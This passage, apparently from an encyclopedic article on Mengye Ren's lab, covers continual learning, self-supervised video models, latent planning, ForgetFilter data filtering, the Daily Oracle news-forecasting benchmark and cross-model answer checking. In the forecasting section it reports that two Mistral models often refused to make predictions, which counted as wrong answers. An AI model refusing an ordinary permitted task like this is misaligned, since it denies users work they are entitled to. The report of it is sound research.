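These theorems prove that replay can be harmful, but not how often it is. The team also found a simple sequence of handwritten-digit tasks in which replay increased a neural network's forgetting. By contrast, *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reported a test in which replay eliminated forgetting. A small language model with 2 million parameters learned four operations on three-digit inputs in sequence, including addition and sorting. It generated its own replay data instead of storing old examples, and an extra term in the loss discouraged changes to its earlier predictions. Replay therefore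 remains a reasonable default, but the linear results are a good reason to check its effect on all earlier tasks, not just on the replayed examples. Another of Ren's projects, ForgetFilter, makes use of forgetting to screen unsafe training data.

### Learning from video and planning

In its vision research, the lab tries to train models on ordinary video without labels. Earlier self-supervised methods tended to learn either what objects are or how they move. *Midway Network* (Hoang and Ren, 2025; ICLR 2026) learns both with one network. The network takes two frames up to a second apart. One part compares the frames and summarises the motion between them. Another part uses this summary and the first frame's features to predict the second frame's features at every location. The prediction error trains both parts together with the image encoder. The network refines its estimate from coarse features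 to fine ones. A learned gate lets the predictor drop the features at a location when an object has moved away, since it would otherwise tend to copy them.

Hoang and Ren trained Midway Network on 70,000 dashcam videos and tested it on two tasks. In segmentation, which labels every pixel by type of object, it scored 39.7, compared with 36.7 for DINO, a leading method for learning from images. In optical flow, which estimates how far each pixel moves, its average error on one benchmark was 7.3 pixels, compared with 16.8 for DINO and 9.7 for CroCo v2, a method suited to motion. A larger CroCo v2 beat the larger Midway Network on flow, with an error of 6.1 pixels against 7.0, but scored only 16.3 on segmentation, compared with 48.2 for Midway Network.

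A model that predicts change, called a world model, can also help an agent choose its actions. It turns images of the current state and the goal into embeddings, predicts where each action would lead, and searches for actions that end near the goal. But the straight-line distance between embeddings can be a poor guide for this search, because two points on either side of a wall may have similar embeddings even though the path between them is long.

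Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning*, addressed this by training the embeddings of successive frames to follow straighter paths. If *v<sub>t</sub>* is the step from one embedding to the next, the extra penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{curv}} = 1 - \frac{v_t \cdot v_{t+1}}{\|v_t\|\,\|v_{t+1}\|}$$

The penalty is 0 when the path continues straight and 1 when it turns at a right angle. The training loss is the error in predicting the next embedding plus this penalty, multiplied by an adjustable weight.

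Ying Wang's team, which included LeCun, also proved why this should help in a simplified case where the embedding changes linearly. Gradient descent works slowly when the planning objective is much steeper in some directions than in others. Let ε measure how far the model's dynamics depart from simply adding the effect of each action to the current state. Over *K* steps, the bound on the ratio between the steepest and shallowest curvature contains the factor

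$$\left(\frac{1+\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\right)^{2(K-1)}$$

For five steps, the factor is about 5 when ε is 0.1 and about 140 when ε is 0.3. Straighter paths therefore allow a much tighter guarantee, though the proof doesn't cover the nonlinear networks in the experiments.

In a simulated U-shaped maze, adding the penalty raised the share of successful plans from 44% to 94% when the system planned once, without correcting itself along the way. The network used features from DINOv2, a pre-trained image encoder, with a small trainable layer on top. The gain was smaller in a task that involved pushing a T-shaped block, where success rose from 70% to 77% for goals within 25 steps. For goals 50 steps away, the same network succeeded only 13% of the time because its prediction errors accumulated.

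*Control-Geometry Straightening for Sampling-Based Latent Planning* (2026) later added the penalty to a different world model, LeWM, and reported straighter paths and better planning. The improvement in planning was clearer on two other tasks than on the block-pushing task, where LeWM already straightened its paths to some extent without the penalty.

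## Language-model studies: unsafe training data, news forecasting and answer checking

Ren's lab also studies the safety and reliability of language models. The Agentic Learning AI Lab's *Adaptive Agents and Foundation Models* page lists safety alignment, personalisation and customisation by outside companies among the uses of models that keep learning. A company that customises a model by fine-tuning it on its own data may include toxic or biased text, and the model can learn from it even if the developer had made the model safe.

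### Filtering unsafe data by what a model forgets

In *Learning and Forgetting Unsafe Examples in Large Language Models* (2024), Zhao, Deng and colleagues studied this risk with custom data that contained biased, toxic or harmful examples. Ren was the last of the paper's five authors. The models readily learned the unsafe examples, but during later safety fine-tuning, the larger models forgot them faster than the rest of the custom data.

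The team measured this with a forgetting rate for each example, defined as the drop in how closely the model's output matches the answer in the custom data over the course of safety fine-tuning. Suppose the data contain an insult and a history question, and the model at first reproduces both answers with a match of 0.9, where 1 is perfect. If safety fine-tuning lowers the match to 0.3 for the insult and 0.8 for the history question, the insult has a much higher forgetting rate. A likely reason is that the safe examples directly contradict the insult but have little to do with history.

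ForgetFilter uses this difference to clean the data. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on all the custom data and then on a set of safe examples. The algorithm computes each custom example's forgetting rate and discards the examples whose rate is above a threshold. The developer then fine-tunes the original model on the remaining examples. As in Ren's work on example reweighting, a trusted set helps determine which noisy examples to use. The method takes more computing time because the developer fine-tunes three times instead of once.

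In a test with LLaMA-7B, an openly available model with 7 billion parameters, the toxicity score was 0.45 without any protection and 0.11 with ForgetFilter. Self-correction, which means prompting the model to avoid harmful answers, lowered the score only to 0.29. ForgetFilter also did better than replay. Ordinary safety fine-tuning after training on the custom data lowered toxicity further, to 0.05, but it also reduced performance on the task the custom data was meant to teach from 76.6 to 68.1, a loss that ForgetFilter largely avoided.

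A model's bias can also return after safety fine-tuning, as Zhao and colleagues found when they exposed a model to biased examples again. Filtering keeps such examples out of the final model's training data, but the developer has to filter each new batch.

ForgetFilter's main practical weakness is that the safe examples must match the kind of harm in the custom data. To remove biased examples, for instance, a developer needs safe examples that deal with bias. The developer therefore has to know in advance which harms to look for, and the filter may miss harms the developer didn't expect.

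In 2025 the AI company Anthropic described on its Alignment Science Blog how it had filtered data at an earlier stage, using a classifier to remove harmful information from pre-training data and then training models from scratch on the rest. The models had less harmful knowledge, and their other abilities did not suffer. Anthropic filtered this early because existing methods struggle to remove such information once a model has learned it. Anthropic wanted to limit dangerous knowledge, while Zhao and colleagues mainly wanted ForgetFilter to prevent bad behaviour.

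Both approaches depend on the cooperation of whoever trains the model. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, O'Brien argues that filtering alone cannot make open-weight models safe, because anyone can download the weights and then fine-tune the model on the missing material or put that material in a prompt. He wants developers to invest in models that resist this kind of tampering. Similarly, a user who wants a model to learn from unsafe examples can leave ForgetFilter out.

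### Forecasting the news

Hui Dai, then a master's student at NYU, built the Daily Oracle benchmark with Teehan and Ren to measure how a model's predictions are affected as its training data goes out of date (*Are LLMs Prescient?*, 2025). The benchmark turns each day's news into forecasting questions, so it always includes some that no existing model has seen, whereas a fixed benchmark can leak into the training data of later models.

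Each day, the system picks six articles from CBS News, CNBC, CNN, Forbes and NPR, three at random and three on the biggest stories. It then uses OpenAI's language models in four steps:

1. Summarise each article and drop those that report no new event.
2. Write two true/false questions, one with the answer yes and one with the answer no, and two multiple-choice questions.
3. Add three wrong options to each multiple-choice question.
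4. Score each question from 0 to 2 on seven criteria, such as whether the answer was unknown before the article appeared, and keep those with at least 13 of the 14 points.

One of the resulting questions is who will go on the injured list before the New York Mets' game on 29 May 2024. The study used 31,510 questions from January 2020 to December 2024.

Four people checked a sample of 60 questions. Their combined verdict on whether to keep a question matched the model's 85% of the time. But they agreed with one another barely more than chance would predict on whether anyone could have known the answer before publication. This may understate their agreement, because agreement statistics can be low when most ratings are the same. Still, some questions that are not really forecasts got through. One example in the paper is how many US states the total solar eclipse of April 2024 will cross, which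 astronomers had calculated long before.

Dai and colleagues tested eight models in three settings. In the closed-book setting, a model answers from what it learned in training. In the constrained open-book setting, a search program supplies up to five relevant articles, all published before the day of the answer and before a cutoff the researchers choose. In the gold article setting, the model gets the article that the question came from, so the task tests reading comprehension rather than forecasting.

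Closed-book accuracy on true/false questions fell from 64.68% at the start of the period to 50.74% at the end. The paper reports this drop of about 14 percentage points as 21.55%, relative to the starting level. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell 6.6 points, from 58.30% to 51.69%. Guessing would give 50% on the true/false questions and 25% on the multiple-choice questions.

Refusals account for part of the true/false decline. Two models from Mistral often refused to predict the future, and the team counted each refusal as a wrong answer. Mixtral-8x7B scored just 36% in 2024, well below chance. Across all eight models, the yearly average fell 11.9 points between 2020 and 2024. Without the two Mistral models, it fell 9.5 points, from 66.7% to 57.2%.

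The headline figures also mix memory with forecasting. A question from 2020 was about the future when the article appeared, but for these models it was about the past. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training data ran to April 2024, so its 81% on the 2020 true/false questions shows how much it remembered. Only questions from after a model's knowledge cutoff test its ability to predict. If losing access to the answers were the main cause of the decline, accuracy should fall faster after the cutoff. The table gives the average change in accuracy from one year to the next, in per cent, for the five models with a known cutoff:

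| Model | Cutoff | True/false, before | True/false, after | Multiple choice, before | Multiple choice, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | −4.8 | −12.4 | −6.3 | −11.8 |
| GPT-4 | April 2023 | −5.8 | −2.0 | −4.2 | −18.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | September 2021 | −4.3 | −3.4 | +0.1 | −0.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | March 2023 | −2.0 | −6.5 | −2.2 | −1.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | July 2024 | −1.4 | −3.7 | −4.5 | −4.1 |

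Accuracy declined faster after the cutoff in six of the ten comparisons, and only Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed this on both types of question. For Claude and Gemma, the period after the cutoff lasted less than a year, which is too short to establish a trend. GPT-3.5 provides the longest test of real forecasting, since every question from 2022 onwards fell after its cutoff. Between 2022 and 2024, its accuracy declined much more slowly than the headline figures suggest, from 59.4% to 56.1% on true/false questions and from 44.4% to 43.1% on multiple-choice questions.

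Recent news articles helped some models but did not stop the decline. Mixtral did better the closer its articles were to the date of the answer. Llama 3 sometimes did worse when the articles were older than its training data. Claude did worse with retrieved articles than without them, perhaps because some were irrelevant.

When given the gold article, most models came close to 90% accuracy, but accuracy still tended to fall over time. Dai and colleagues concluded that the models' internal representations had become outdated, so they handled recent topics less well even when given the answer. They argued that models need continued pre-training as well as access to new documents. But the questions may also have become harder, since a model that can read the answer should not need to know much about the topic. Testing newer models on the same questions would help separate these explanations.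 In January 2025 the Agentic Learning AI Lab shared an NYU summary that reported a 20% drop even with the source articles, but in the published paper the drop of about that size comes from the closed-book tests.

Dai and colleagues also ran a closed-book test on true/false questions written by users of public forecasting platforms, but accuracy fluctuated without a visible trend. They blamed the data. In a sample of 50 of these questions, only 28% were well defined, and after filtering there were on average just 26 a month before October 2022. That explanation is fair, but it means the evidence for a smooth decline comes from questions that language models wrote.

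All eight models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores don't show what current models can do. The method has stayed more useful than the results because the system kept producing new questions after the study ended.

### When checking answers helps

For many questions, users have no answer key and may ask a second model to check the first model's answer. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied when this improves the result. They tested 37 open models from seven families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on nine sets of problems. A solver answers a problem, and a verifier reads both the problem and the answer and judges whether the answer is correct. If the verifier rejects it, the solver tries again.

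A verifier's accuracy can be a misleading guide to its usefulness. If the solver is right 95% of the time, a verifier that approves everything is 95% accurate but improves nothing. Lu and colleagues therefore defined verifier gain:

$$\text{gain} = \text{precision} - \text{solver accuracy}$$

Precision is the share of approved answers that are correct. Suppose a solver gets 60 of 100 problems right, and a verifier approves 54 of the correct answers and 12 of the 40 wrong ones. Precision is 54/66, or about 82%, a gain of 22 points over the solver's 60% accuracy. If a more lenient verifier approves the same 54 correct answers but 24 wrong ones, precision falls to 54/78, or about 69%, and the gain falls to 9 points.

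The formula assumes the solver can try as often as necessary. To test it in practice, the team ran 144 pairs of solvers and verifiers with a limit of ten attempts per problem. The predicted gains tracked the real ones, more closely with ten attempts than with three.

Checking worked best when the solver and verifier came from different families, and models gained least from checking their own answers. Better solvers were no better at improving their own work. They were also more likely to approve a wrong answer if they or a model in the same family had produced it. Across pairs of different models, verifiers approved more wrong answers when their own solutions resembled the solver's. Lu and colleagues compared this with people's tendency to trust reasoning like their own.

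Training models to reason strengthened the contrast. It improved the Qwen3 models' problem-solving by 35.4% on average and made them more useful for checking other model families' answers, but it reduced their gains from checking their own. One explanation is that these models already check their work as they solve a problem, and a mistake they miss then may well be one they miss again. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

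Part of the difference also has a simpler explanation. A solver that is right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 points, while one that is right half the time can gain 50. A strong model that checks itself has little room to improve, but some of the solvers it checks from other families are much weaker. Similarity is also hard to separate from accuracy, because two accurate models will often write similar solutions. However, the rise in wrongly approved answers does not depend on how much a solver can gain, so a bias towards familiar reasoning remains plausible.

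Verification helped most with mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles, where checking a solution can be much easier than finding one. It helped less with factual questions, because a verifier that lacks the relevant fact can't check the answer. Lu and colleagues also classed matrix multiplication as harder to check, writing incorrectly that there is no shortcut for checking a product. A well-known shortcut is to multiply both sides by a random vector and compare the results, though a language model may not use it.

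The practical advice for building such a system is to choose a verifier from a different model family than the solver, especially if the solver is a strong reasoning model. The study covered single answers, so it doesn't show how well this works for agents that take many steps and respond to feedback.

### Public statements on AI risk

Ren signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The center listed him as a signatory by 31 May 2023. Three of his collaborators, Hinton, Grosse and Simon Kornblith, also signed.

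The statement is a single sentence and proposes no policy. The Center for AI Safety wrote in its *AI Safety Newsletter 65* that it had meant to establish a consensus about the risks, unlike another group's letter, which called for a specific measure. Ren's signature therefore shows that he considered the risk of extinction serious in 2023, but not what he thought governments or companies should do about it.

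The ForgetFilter paper is more specific. In its impact statement, Jiachen Zhao, Zhun Deng, David Madras, James Zou and Ren called restricting the release of open-sourced models "vital". Because the statement has five authors, it is weaker evidence of Ren's views than one in his name alone would be. It does fit the paper's findings that the models learned unsafe examples easily and that bias returned after safety fine-tuning.

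Others argued in an open letter that open release benefits safety because it lets many researchers examine a model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards. Anthropic did not sign the letter and published its own response. The software developer Simon Willison discussed the letter on his blog in August 2026.

Ren does not appear to have explained his views on AI risk or regulation at length in any interview or essay. In 2025 he posted on Bluesky mainly about research, conference news, US politics and academic life.
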